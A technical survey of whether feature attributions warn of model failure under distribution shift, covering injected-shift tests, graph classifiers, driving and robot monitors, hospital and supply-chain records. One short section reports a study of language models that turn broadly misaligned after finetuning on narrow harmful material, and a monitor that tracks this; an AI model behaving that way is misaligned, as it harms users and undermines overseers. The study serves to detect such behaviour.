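Noise can ruin predictions without changing average attributions, because an average does not depend on which value belongs to which case. If a computer error shuffled the ages of all the patients in the emergency department, a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature would predict each patient's admission using somebody else's age. But the distribution of attributions to age would stay exactly the same, and so would their average size.

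Zafar and colleagues describe the injected changes as covariate shift, but adding noise to the inputs while leaving the outcomes unchanged also changes the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. A recorded value of 2 then corresponds, on average, to a true value of 1, but the model still responds as if the true value were 2. Part of the drop in performance therefore comes from concept shift, which attributions from a fixed model can't reveal.

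### Errors that fall on one group

In a separate test on the reoffending data, Zafar and colleagues altered age and race and compared two groups of defendants. Under the stronger change, the random forest's rate of false positives (people wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend) rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group, and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group. Age was not among the five largest TreeSHAP features before or after the change, so checking only the top five would not have revealed the source of the problem.

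Zafar and colleagues call this a fairness blind spot of local explanations, but it comes at least partly from how they summarised the attributions. Accuracy stayed nearly level only because the model also labelled more of the actual reoffenders correctly, so it labelled many more people overall as likely to reoffend. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the share of the group labelled likely to reoffend rose by about 28 percentage points, which could have been measured without knowing any outcomes. A large rise in predicted probabilities would also have to appear in the signed SHAP values, but ranking the features by average absolute size removed that information.

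Another part of FMMO estimates performance from the model's own confidence, without using labels or attributions. It stayed within its normal range on the spending survey under noise, where the random forest lost almost no performance. It raised an alarm on the crime data under rescaling, where the forest lost 9 points, and on the synthetic data under noise, where the loss was large. In these cases, it tracked the loss in performance better than the TreeSHAP ranking did.

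Another part trains a decision tree to imitate the model, once on the original data and once on the altered data, and compares the top features of the two trees. Zafar and colleagues recommend this method because the top features changed in almost every test. But when noise was added to the spending survey, the random forest's tree kept only two of its top five features, while the forest's AUC fell by 0.01 points. The method is therefore sensitive to shifts but a poor measure of how much they hurt performance.

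### Explaining a shift with labels or subgroups

Two recent methods try to explain a shift after an alarm has signalled it. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces SGShift, which looks for the features whose relation to the outcome has changed. It needs labelled cases from the new data. It assumes that the change involves few features, and searches for a small set that accounts for the model's loss of performance. One version adds *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that carry no information of their own about the outcome, and counts a real feature as shifted only if it does clearly better than its copy.

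In simulations, the researchers knew which features had shifted and measured how well each method ranked them above the others. With 500 features, the comparison methods' performance collapsed, but SGShift's did not. With a very weak signal, two versions of SGShift kept an AUC above 0.9. The knockoff version lost some power but still beat the comparison methods, which included one using SHAP, by more than 0.15. SGShift also worked when many features had shifted, although it assumes that only a few have.

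According to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, SGShift requires few labelled cases from the new data. If the hospital's new day unit changed how arrival by ambulance relates to admission, SGShift could in principle identify arrival by ambulance as the affected feature. Like loss attributions, it is useful for diagnosis and repair, but not for early warning.

The other method, from *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), needs no labels but explains only why a model's *average prediction* has changed. It uses Shapley values to divide that change among shifts in the make-up of the population, with subgroups defined by the branches of a decision tree. For a model that predicts house prices, the average prediction was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income areas. Over half of this difference came from high-income areas having more houses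 with over six rooms, and from fewer of those large houses having more than one bedroom.

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 natural shifts between US states and years in Census data. For each type of model, changes in just seven subgroup proportions left an average of less than 6% of the change in the mean prediction unexplained. The method's faithfulness score, a correlation between the attributions and the effect of adjusting each proportion separately, had a median of 0.998. Two adapted methods that use optimal transport scored 0.875 and 0.755. These scores are not fully comparable, because Bewley and colleagues tested their own method by re-weighting cases and the other two by altering cases.

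In the emergency department, such an explanation would miss most of the harm. When the share of ambulance patients rose from 32% to 40%, the model's average prediction rose from 30% to 33%. ShapShift would attribute all three points to the larger share of ambulance patients. Under label shift, though, actual admissions rose by 20 points, and the explanation would not cover the 17 points that the model did not predict.

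### What injected shifts leave out

Researchers need injected shifts because they can't check an attribution without knowing which feature changed. But they also choose how large the change is and whether it harms performance. Zafar and colleagues chose a rescaling that substantially reduced performance, so any alarm would coincide with a harmful shift. A hospital doesn't know how many of the shifts it encounters will be harmful. If only one in twenty is, and a monitor responds to all of them, 95% of its alarms will be false.

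Injected noise also tends to alter features independently and leave outcomes unchanged, whereas in Southampton the pandemic changed the patients and the admission rate together. The spending survey allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of shift. On the real 2020 data, eight of the random forest's ten largest features kept their place, but only two of the boosted trees' did. After artificial rescaling, two of the forest's and five of the boosted trees' did, so a threshold tuned on the artificial shift would not have suited either model in 2020.

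Injected shifts are harder to use for extreme events that have never occurred, because the true outcomes are unknown. A researcher can raise every temperature in a dataset to 42°C, but keeping the old electricity loads would make the labels wrong. Creating new loads would require assuming how demand responds to that heat, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

Most of these experiments also apply the whole shift in one step, so they can't show whether attributions change before performance does. In *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) give a hypothetical example of how attributions might change first. A camera slowly rotates because its hinge is failing. A robust face detector's predictions stay the same for a while, but the attributions move to different pixels and could serve as an "early warning system". They left the idea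 for future work.

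## Experiments that time the warning against the failure

Testing whether changes in attributions warn of failure in advance requires a model whose inputs deteriorate in a known order and two times recorded for every run: when the attributions trigger an alarm and when performance falls. Szandala and Raczkowski recorded both for a graph classifier. Researchers working on self-driving cars and robots have also measured how early warnings come, but usually relative to a crash or a failed task rather than a fall in accuracy.

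### How a second cue can create a lead

Suppose every seriously ill patient arrives by ambulance and has abnormal vital signs. An admission model predicts a 90% chance of admission if at least one of these features is present and 10% if neither is. With a healthy walk-in patient as the baseline, the attribution method splits the 80-point difference equally, giving each feature 40 points.

In March, a software change stops the hospital's records from showing who came by ambulance. The model still predicts 90% because of the vital signs. Their attribution rises to 80 points, while the ambulance's falls to 0. In May, the feed from the vital-sign monitors breaks as well, and the prediction drops to 10%. Monitoring the attributions could have raised an alarm in March, two months before the predictions failed. If the model had needed both the ambulance record and the vital signs to predict 90%,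 its predictions would have failed in March, when its attributions changed.

Szandala and Raczkowski call the second cue a "plan B" and argue that there can be no lead time without one. But the March alarm only shows that the model has lost its back-up. It doesn't predict that the vital-sign feed will break. A simple count of ambulance arrivals would also have dropped to zero in March, so in this example monitoring attributions gives no earlier warning than monitoring the inputs.

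### A graph classifier with two patterns

In the main experiment, each case is a graph of 25 points, or nodes. The classifier has to recognise graphs that contain a pattern of seven densely linked nodes. There are two such patterns, A and B. About a third of the positive graphs contain only B and the rest contain both, so B alone is always enough for the right answer, but the classifier may also learn to use A. A second network produces the learned mask, which gives every edge a weight.

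Both networks then stay fixed while 64 new graphs arrive at each of 130 steps. The first 45 steps are the reference window, which supplies the training data and the threshold for conformal sets with 90% coverage. In the gradual tests, pattern A deteriorates between steps 55 and 79, and pattern B between steps 91 and 115. A standard change detector adds up deviations from the reference window and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Szandala and Raczkowski apply this detector to the attributions to get the alarm time, and to coverage to get the harm onset.

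Coverage was an unreliable measure of harm when the classifier was almost certain about every reference case. The conformal threshold then fell close to zero, and harmless changes pushed coverage as much as 53 percentage points below its target. Some of the graphs were made harder to classify to avoid this.

### Two corrections and two alarms

The simplest monitor would average the mask over each batch and check whether the most important edges lose weight. One fault is that an edge's average falls when fewer graphs contain it, even if the classifier would use it exactly as before. Suppose an edge occurs in 80% of the graphs and gets a weight of 0.5 whenever it occurs, so its average is 0.40. If it later occurs in only 40% of them, its average falls to 0.20. Dividing each average by the share of graphs that contain the edge gives 0.5 both times.

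They tested this correction with a decoy, a third pattern that faded along with A but did not affect the answer. When the alarm went off, they ranked the edges by how much importance each had lost. With the correction, 62% of the top-ranked edges belonged to A. Without it, none did, because the decoy's edges filled the top of the list.

The simple measure's other fault is that it depends on how the nodes are numbered. Comparing the edge between nodes 3 and 7 across graphs makes sense only if those numbers refer to the same objects in each graph. When the researchers randomly renumbered the nodes, which doesn't change the graph's structure, the measure moved by 0.69, where 1 would mean that the important edges had lost all their weight. They therefore grouped edges by *structural role*. Each node falls into one of four bins according to how many edges it has, and an edge's role is the pair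 of bins at its two ends, which makes ten possible roles. Renumbering the nodes does not affect this new measure.

The main alarm, called the mass channel, measures how much weight the six most important roles (the set *K*) have lost:

$$D(t)=\frac{\sum_{\rho\in K} c_{\text{ref}}(\rho)-\sum_{\rho\in K} c_t(\rho)}{\sum_{\rho\in K} c_{\text{ref}}(\rho)},\qquad c_t(\rho)=\frac{m_t(\rho)}{\varphi_{\text{ref}}(\rho)}$$

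Here *m* is the total mask weight on edges with role ρ in an average graph, and φ is the number of such edges in the reference window. The other alarm, the distributional channel, converts the values for all roles into shares and measures their total variation distance from the reference shares. It can detect weight moving between roles when the total stays the same.

The formula for the mass channel largely undoes the first correction. Suppose a role has 20 edges per graph, each with a weight of 0.5, and half of them disappear while the rest keep their weight. Dividing the total weight by the current number of edges still gives 0.5. The mass channel divides by the old number instead, which gives 0.25, so it registers a 50% loss even though the explainer gives each remaining edge the same weight as before. Szandala and Raczkowski chose the old number so that the channel would respond when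 edges vanish. When they used the current number, the lead in the test that removes A's nodes fell from 13 steps to 6.5. About half of that lead therefore came from counting vanished edges, which is information about the inputs.

### Leads in six tests

Szandala and Raczkowski registered their predictions for six kinds of change before running the experiment, and repeated each test with 30 random seeds. They added a seventh test in which they expected coverage to fail without an alarm. The table shows median leads in steps. For the mass channel, the figure in brackets is the share of runs in which the alarm came before the harm.

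| What changes | Prediction | Mass channel | Either channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's edges gradually become rarer | lead | +9 (70%) | +14.5 |
| A's nodes gradually disappear | lead | +13 (93%) | +13 |
| A's nodes disappear while irrelevant edges appear | lead | +8 (70%) | +8 |
| A's edges are rerouted through new nodes | lead | −14 (7%) | +8.5 |
| A and B collapse at once | no lead | −1 (3%) | 0 |
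| Irrelevant edges appear, without harm | no alarm | no alarms in 30 runs | 1 alarm in 10 new runs |
| Background edges multiply, with harm | no alarm | no alarms in 30 runs | alarms in 29 of 30 runs |

Five of the six registered predictions held. As expected, there was no lead in the sudden collapse, because there was never a period when one pattern had failed and the other still worked. This case is a useful control because a monitor that was merely quicker than the coverage detector would have shown a lead there too.

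The rerouting prediction failed badly. The new edges joined nodes with about as many links as the nodes the old edges had joined, so they fell into the same roles and replaced the lost weight. Making the roles coarser or finer did not help. The distributional channel does warn before the failure in this test, but Szandala and Raczkowski added it after seeing the prediction fail. They set its threshold on 20 of the harmless runs and then got one false alarm in the other ten. They call the rerouting result a recovered failure rather than a confirmed prediction.

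In the last test, covariate shift broke the coverage guarantee in all 30 runs, but the mass channel raised no alarm in any of them. The extra background edges made the classifier less reliable, but the patterns it relied on were still there. The distributional channel raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 runs. Szandala and Raczkowski count these alarms against its specificity, since it responds to changes in the graph as well as to changes in what the model relies on. The alarms were still correct for a user who wants to know about any kind of harm.

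The mass channel raised no alarm in two tests, but both tests add edges, and the channel counts only losses. They therefore can't show whether it would raise a false alarm when irrelevant edges disappear.

### Models with and without a fallback

The 30 classifiers learned from the same kind of data, but they did not all learn to use B equally well. Before any drift, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted pattern A from the reference graphs and measured each classifier's accuracy. Eighteen stayed above 96%, a threshold the researchers had also registered in advance, and twelve did not.

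Among the eighteen with a good fallback, the alarm came before the harm in every run of the test that removed A's nodes, with a median lead of 29 steps. The median lead was 20.5 steps when A's edges became rarer and 14 in the mixed test. Among the other twelve, the median lead in these tests was −3.5 steps, and the alarm came before the harm in fewer than half of the runs. Their coverage fell as soon as A faded, before or at about the same time as the alarm.

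This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. It fits the timing in a smaller set of runs, where the mask changed one or two steps after A stopped being useful and never before. Accuracy fell within a step of the last pattern disappearing. The median gap between the loss of A and the fall in accuracy was 33 steps.

A model's owner could in principle run the same check before using the model, but the check requires labelled data and a guess about which cue will fail first. That guess may be wrong for an extreme event that has never happened.

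The schedule also determines how long a lead can be. The researchers set B to begin fading 36 steps after A. Across 150 runs, leads were longer when coverage took longer to fail after the drift began, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation is automatic because both intervals end at the harm onset. An alarm that always came five steps after the drift began would produce a perfect correlation.

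None of the controls includes a run in which A fades and B stays intact. In such a run the alarm would presumably sound as it did in the others, but coverage might never fail. The lead times therefore depend on a second failure following the first, and we can't infer from them how often such an alarm precedes harm in ordinary use, where the second cue may last for years.

### Comparison with monitors that don't use attributions

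A fair comparison requires every monitor to have the same false-alarm rate, so Szandala and Raczkowski set each one to the lowest threshold that produced no alarm in the 30 harmless runs. The main competing monitor uses only the number of edges at each node (its degree) and measures how far the distribution of degrees has moved from the reference window. Another monitor compares the classifier's internal representations of the graphs.

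| Monitor | Median lead, all harmful runs | A's edges become rarer | A's edges rerouted | Alarms when background edges multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of the nodes | +8 | +9 | +22 | 100% |
| Internal representations | 0 | +13 | −13 | 97% |
| Mass channel | +3 | +14 | −10 | 0% |
| Distributional channel | −0.5 | +4 | +4 | 93% |
| Both attribution channels | +5 | +10 | +4 | 93% |
| Attributions by individual edge | +10.5 | +22 | +25 | 0% |

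Overall, the plain count of edges warned 8 steps before the failure, and the mass channel 3 steps before. The count also caught every run in which covariate shift broke the guarantee. An analyst who could run only one of the two would do better with the count, at least on these graphs, but would need to tune it carefully. At the default threshold that the researchers used for all monitors, the count raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs, while the mass channel raised none.

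The last row is more favourable to attributions, with the longest overall lead in the table. It uses the first correction but not the second, so it tracks each edge separately and divides by how often the edge currently occurs. This works only when every node keeps its identity, so the researchers set it aside for evolving graphs. But a table of hospital data keeps the same columns, so this row may be the closest parallel to ordinary SHAP monitoring. The researchers' baselines do not include the matching input monitor, which would track how often each edge occurs.

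The thresholds come from the same 30 harmless runs that produced no false alarms. Even if 30 new harmless runs also produced none, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

The classifier's uncertainty gave no lead at any threshold. The lead also depended on the type of explanation. In a set of ten runs, the learned mask led by 24.5 steps and a gradient-based attribution by 22. A third method, which scored each edge by whether deleting it would flip the prediction, lagged by 7 steps and never came first, because its scores hardly change until the prediction is about to change.

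### Bitcoin transactions

Szandala and Raczkowski also used Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, some of them labelled "illicit" or "licit". Each case is one transaction and its neighbourhood in the network, up to 30 nodes. The nodes have no lasting identity, and randomly renumbering them changed the simple measure by 0.83.

The data include a real shock at step 43, when the authorities shut down a darknet market, after which illicit transactions looked different. The researchers trained the classifier on steps 1 to 12, calibrated it on steps 13 to 25, and monitored it from step 26. In 15 repetitions, neither attribution channel raised an alarm before or at the shutdown, nor did a monitor of the share of transactions predicted to be illicit. The weight on the important roles rose while coverage collapsed.

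They explain the miss by saying the event was so sudden that there was no period when one cue had failed and another still worked. However, coverage of the illicit class collapsed in 14 of the 15 repetitions, at a median of three steps before the shutdown. So there was some earlier deterioration, and the attributions did not reveal it either.

Here, too, the failure on a rare class did not show in the overall score. With a single conformal threshold for all transactions, about 90% of which were licit, overall coverage rose from 90% in the calibration period to 93% after the shutdown, while coverage of illicit transactions fell from 68% to 8%.

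Because the real event was abrupt, the researchers also injected a gradual drift. They shuffled the transactions to remove any natural trend, then gradually deleted each transaction's best-connected neighbour. Later they replaced the features of illicit transactions with those of licit ones, as if criminals had learned to imitate ordinary customers. The mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 repetitions. Harm began in 14 of them, a median of 27 steps after the alarm, and the alarm came first in 13. In 15 runs without drift, it raised no false alarms.

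This lead depends heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers first deleted neighbours, which triggered the alarm, and then introduced the imitation, an unrelated change that caused most of the harm. Deleting neighbours removes edges, and the mass channel registers missing edges whether or not the classifier has changed what it relies on. The degree monitor also reacted, with a lead of 32 steps.

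It also raised two false alarms in its 15 runs without drift, while the mass channel raised none. The researchers present this as the mass channel's main advantage, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the monitors' thresholds were not matched in this test. Zero alarms in 15 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

Two further choices limit how far the results apply to a working system. The researchers used the true labels to keep equal numbers of illicit and licit transactions in each batch, which a real monitor could not do. They also had to measure harm by accuracy, because the conformal sets almost always included "illicit" as a possible answer, which kept coverage of that class high without narrowing down the answer. Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that early warning of naturally arising, gradual harm in real graph streams remains untested.

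### Attention maps in simulated driving

A few seconds' warning may be enough for a person to take over a self-driving car. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to predict when a simulated car would leave the road. The car's neural network, trained only on sunny conditions, chooses a steering angle from front-camera images. For each image, they used SmoothGrad to compute how strongly each pixel affects the angle, and they called the result an attention map. The map concentrates on the edges of the lane on a normal stretch of road, but part of the weight may spread to the background before a failure.

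The monitor reduces each map to a single number in one of three ways: the average intensity, the average change from the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal maps. It raises an alarm if the highest number in any second exceeds a threshold that only 5% of seconds should exceed in sunny driving.

The test set contained 349 failures, which occurred on 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness and on 20 sunny laps with deliberately faulty networks, such as ones trained on wrong steering angles. For each failure, the researchers checked whether there was an alarm one, two and three seconds before the car left the road. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

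The version based on changes between maps caught 98% of failures three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves, caught 75%. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, later repeated the comparison in the same simulator with 265 failures of these kinds and added two measures of uncertainty. The first, called a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the steering network from different random starts and measures how much they disagree. The second switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its answer varies.

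The first number in each cell is the percentage of failures caught. The second is precision, the percentage of alarms that were correct.

| Study and monitor | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: attention maps (ThirdEye) | 100 / 45 | 99 / 44 | 98 / 44 |
| 2022: autoencoder on images (SelfOracle) | 96 / 35 | 87 / 31 | 75 / 27 |
| 2024: ensemble of 10 networks | 100 / 81 | 98 / 81 | 88 / 77 |
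| 2024: random switching-off, 32 samples | 98 / 39 | 95 / 38 | 83 / 34 |
| 2024: SelfOracle | 94 / 67 | 79 / 60 | 64 / 53 |
| 2024: ThirdEye | 93 / 25 | 89 / 25 | 82 / 24 |

In the later study, the ensemble caught more failures than the attention maps at every distance, raised far fewer false alarms, and ran about 105 times faster. The attention maps still beat SelfOracle on the faulty networks, where the images look normal until the car goes astray, but not in bad weather.

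Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor the false alarm setting that worked best for it. ThirdEye's stayed at 5%, or an expected false alarm every 20 seconds of sunny driving, while the ensemble's was 0.1%, or one every 17 minutes. A stricter setting should make a monitor miss more failures, so the ensemble's advantage is probably larger than the percentages indicate. It's unclear why ThirdEye did worse than in 2022. The later study used each recording's actual frame rate instead of assuming 15 images per second, and it included fewer of the recorded failures.

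Neither study shows when the warnings began. The researchers looked for an alarm within a given second, so a monitor that sounded for the whole lap would score 100% at every distance. This may have happened to some extent with the faulty networks, for which ThirdEye's results hardly changed between one and three seconds. Stocco and colleagues suggest that these cars' uncertainty was high all along. Both studies count false alarms only on normal sunny laps, so an alarm that sounds for a minute in light rain while the car drives well doesn't lower the score.

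The warning's lead time also depends on whether it is measured against a crash or against a drop in accuracy. A steering network's errors add up until the car leaves the road. If the network starts to steer wrongly four seconds before the crash and the alarm sounds three seconds before it, the lead is +3 seconds against the crash but −1 second against the drop in accuracy. The warning is still valuable because three seconds may be enough to brake, but it doesn't support the claim that attributions change before a model's outputs get worse.

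*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs a network's internal features, using a system that plans a car's path. The monitors predicted in which frames the planned path would be far off. One that used the internal features, which are not attributions, reached an AUC of 0.868. Another that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features brought no clear improvement.

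### Robots and the problem of the clock

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, monitored four neural networks that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". They measured each network's attention to different parts of the image, weighted by its effect on the next movement. They added up this attention separately for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the robot's gripper and everything else.

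The monitor compares how these four numbers change over time with how they change in a successful attempt, allowing for differences in speed. It stops the robot after three consecutive seconds in which the difference is larger than is normal for successful attempts. It needs examples of success but none of failure.

With reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 106 of 118 failed attempts and 16 of 402 successful ones. The median stop came between 5 and 11.5 seconds into a 20-second attempt, depending on the network. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same rule to the robot's movements instead of its attention, it caught about 96 of the failures, with a similar rate of false stops. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the four networks. In most of the failures that the attention monitor did not catch, the network attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

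These times are hard to convert into warning leads. An attempt counts as failed when the 20 seconds run out, so any earlier stop looks like an early warning. In one example, the robot's attention moved from the bowl to a plate at about four seconds, and the monitor stopped it at five, when it was already going after the wrong object. The study doesn't give the time of the first serious mistake in each attempt, which would be a better harm onset.

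A monitor with no information about the robot can do well in tests of this kind. If a test ends as soon as the robot succeeds, successful attempts are short, while failed ones run to the time limit. Suppose successes take 8 to 12 seconds and the limit is 20. A fixed alarm at 13 seconds catches every failure seven seconds before the attempt ends and never interrupts a success.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a simple clock through the same evaluation as FIPER, an established failure detector for robots that doesn't use attributions. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On one task, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71. In a separate experiment with 816 new attempts, changing only the rule for when an attempt ends raised the clock's score from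 0.50, which is chance, to 0.965.

Darwish and colleagues also recorded each attempt until success or the time limit, and they didn't compare their monitor with a clock. One of the monitor's two measures checks whether the full sequence of attention has appeared yet, so it may partly work as a clock. Without that measure, the monitor caught 63% of failures for one network and 67% for another, down from 87% for both.

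Li and colleagues suggest comparing only attempts that are still running at a given time, because a clock gives all of them the same score. Metrics that give more credit for earlier alarms also help. On such a metric, the clock never did significantly better than the detector.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still raise too many alarms to be usable. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of a robot network to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. When part of the camera image was covered, it separated the last 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. But at the threshold they chose, it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt when the image was unaltered. Its AUC fell to 0.689 when the image was shifted sideways instead of covered.

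### A timed test in language-model training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) defines lead time as the graph study does. It covers language models that are trained on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, and then begin to behave badly on other subjects. The monitor estimates the share of bad answers from the model's internal representations, not from attributions. Harm onset is the training step at which the true share first passes 6%, and the alarm is the step at which the estimated share first does.

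In the 24 runs with dates for both the alarm and the harm, four alarms came early, 16 came at the same step as the harm and four came late. The leads ranged from −10 to +20 steps, with a median of 0. A perfect estimate of the *current* share would always have a lead of 0, so this result is close to what an accurate monitor of this kind should give. Such a monitor could save the work of grading the model's answers at every step, but to give advance notice, a monitor has to track something that changes before the bad answers appear.

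## Historical records of the pandemic and other real shifts

Replaying historical records avoids the main weakness of injected shifts, which is that the researcher chooses how the data change. The researcher trains a model on the earliest records, then runs it on the later ones in order, as if it were in use. However, the researcher usually has only one shock to study and already knows when it happened.

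### An emergency department in early 2020

Duckworth and colleagues had records of 82,402 visits to Southampton's emergency department from April 2019 to April 2020. They trained boosted trees on the first 40,309 visits and tested them on the next 37,367, which ran up to the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and on the last 4,726, which took place during the lockdown. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 during it.

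They then computed SHAP values for every test visit and converted each patient's absolute values into shares. Without this step, the jump in the admission rate would have raised the average size of all the attributions together. The weekly averages changed as follows:

| Feature | Share of attribution in the pandemic | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | rose, then fell back | Staff recorded vital signs more often and used them to assess COVID-19 risk |
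| Triage discriminator (detail about the complaint) | rose, then fell back | Staff entered signs of infection here, such as low blood oxygen |
| Means of arrival | rose and stayed high | Walk-in patients stopped coming |
| Complaint, at registration and at triage | fell | The system had no COVID-19 category yet, so staff entered "unwell adult" |
| Number of existing conditions | fell | None given |

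The three rising features gained weight both before and during the lockdown, while the weekly AUROC for March stayed within its error bars. Duckworth and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so although this looks like an early warning, we can't tell when an alarm would have been raised. They also found that the number of walk-ins, the average age and the share of patients with recorded vital signs changed sharply at the onset of the pandemic, and a hospital could have plotted all three without a model.

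Respiration rate also peaked in December 2019, probably because of influenza, but the AUROC was stable then. An alarm set to catch the rise in March might therefore have sounded in December too, falsely indicating that the model was failing. Duckworth and colleagues regard the December peak as useful because a hospital could use it to detect that a virus is spreading.

The AUROC may also have started to fall earlier than could be detected from the weekly figures. Its 95% interval for the lockdown patients is about ±0.012. With about 850 patients a week, the interval for a single week would be about ±0.027, nearly as large as the whole drop of 0.030. In the busier weeks before the lockdown, it would have been just under ±0.02, still too wide to reveal a drop of 0.015. An average attribution can usually be estimated more precisely from the same number of patients, so if attributions appear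 to change before the AUROC does, part of that lead could come from the difference in precision.

The study makes a better case for using attributions for diagnosis. During the lockdown, the model's average precision rose only because a larger share of patients needed admission. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model wrongly predicted admission for a larger share of the patients who went home. The attributions showed that the complaint fields had become less informative, and the records showed that this was because a category was missing. A hospital could add that category.

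Duckworth and colleagues also suggest that if performance falls while the attributions stay the same, the relation between patients and outcomes has probably changed. This test needs labels, and it gives only a hint because average attributions can also stay the same under some covariate shifts. They acknowledge that their method can't formally detect concept shift.

### A coding error that the overall loss hid

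Once a hospital knows the outcomes, it can use the loss attributions described earlier to trace the model's errors to features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tested this on 147,000 procedures at two hospitals. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room. They trained it on the first year of records and simulated its deployment on the next three.

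Two thirds of the way through the data, researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common programming mistake. The swap was not visible in the model's squared error, averaged over 1,000 neighbouring procedures. But the loss attribution for "room 6" went from negative to positive, which means the feature had begun to make predictions worse.

The mistake did not show up in the overall error because few procedures took place in these rooms. If the two rooms had 2% of all procedures and the error there rose by 25%, the overall error would rise by only 0.5%. Counting how often each room appeared would not have revealed the mistake either if both were equally busy.

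Plots for other features revealed two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. Soon after the replay began, the loss attribution for general anaesthesia spiked. The hospital traced this to a broken link in its record system that had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some patients. The second problem involved a feature marking a heart procedure, ablation for atrial fibrillation, which gradually went from reducing the model's error to increasing it. New catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure faster, but the model still predicted the old durations.

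The faster heart procedure is a real example of concept shift, so only a method that uses the actual durations could reveal it. Durations are available the same day, so needing labels causes little delay here. The hospital could have noticed the problem in the loss attributions before it noticed it in the overall error, though not before the predictions had started to go wrong.

A simpler check might have worked as well. Lundberg and colleagues compared their plots with the overall error, but they could also have used the same durations to calculate the average error for each room and each type of procedure, which would probably have revealed the planted mistake too. Loss attributions have the advantage that nobody needs to decide in advance which groups to compare.

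A monitor for 2,185 features also needs a strict threshold. At a 1% level, about 22 features would raise a false alarm in each period. The trend for the heart procedure has a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so it would pass a much stricter threshold. For the swapped rooms, the researchers already knew which plot to look at, so the test doesn't show how easily someone would have found that plot among the others.

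### One shift, eight supply-chain tasks

Attributions might also help before a shift by showing which models are most exposed to one. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) proposes measuring this exposure by *SHAP concentration* (*C*), the top feature's share of all attribution. In the earlier admission example, *C* was 50% in the reference window.

Lee tested the measure on a company's supply-chain records, using eight tasks in which a model fills in details of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained boosted trees (LightGBM) on records from before February 2020, used records from February to July to compute the concentration and calibrate conformal sets with 90% coverage, and tested the models on later records. The coverage figures are averages over 50 training runs.

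| Task | Possible answers | Concentration | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
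| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

The rank correlation between concentration and loss of coverage is 0.833. Adding eight datasets from other fields raises it to 0.853. Three standard shift detectors, which compare only the inputs, found a shift in every task, but their readings correlated with the loss of coverage at no more than 0.19.

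That comparison is a weak test of the detectors because the tasks share their inputs. Lee lists one set of inputs for the five order-level tasks and another for the three item-level tasks. A detector that looks only at inputs should therefore give one reading for each group, and its correlation with the loss of coverage would be either 0.17 or −0.17, depending on which group scored higher. No input monitor could have explained why payment terms failed and sales office did not. A fairer comparison is with the number of possible answers, which alone has a correlation of 0.743. With eight tasks, Lee could not separate its effect from concentration's. Across all 16 datasets, concentration still had a correlation of 0.771 after adjustment for the number of answers, while the number of answers had none after adjustment for concentration.

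Four of the eight added datasets are controls with no real shift, so their coverage was not expected to fall. Their concentration happened to be low, so including them favours the hypothesis without testing it. Among the 12 datasets with a shift, the correlation is still between about 0.63 and 0.86, depending on the exact losses in two datasets that Lee classes as robust.

The measure describes exposure and does not predict when a failure will happen. When Lee repeated the test using only data from 2018 and 2019, the three tasks that later collapsed lost at most 2 points of coverage. The main test also takes the concentration from records of the pandemic's first months, so it is not strictly a pre-pandemic forecast.

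The changes in attributions during the shift pose a greater problem for ordinary monitoring. In Lee's example of a task that failed, the top feature stayed in first place while its attribution grew 4.5-fold. In the example of a robust task, several features' attributions grew 10- to 20-fold and the ranking changed. An alarm based on the order of features would therefore have been more likely to flag the model that still worked than the one that failed.

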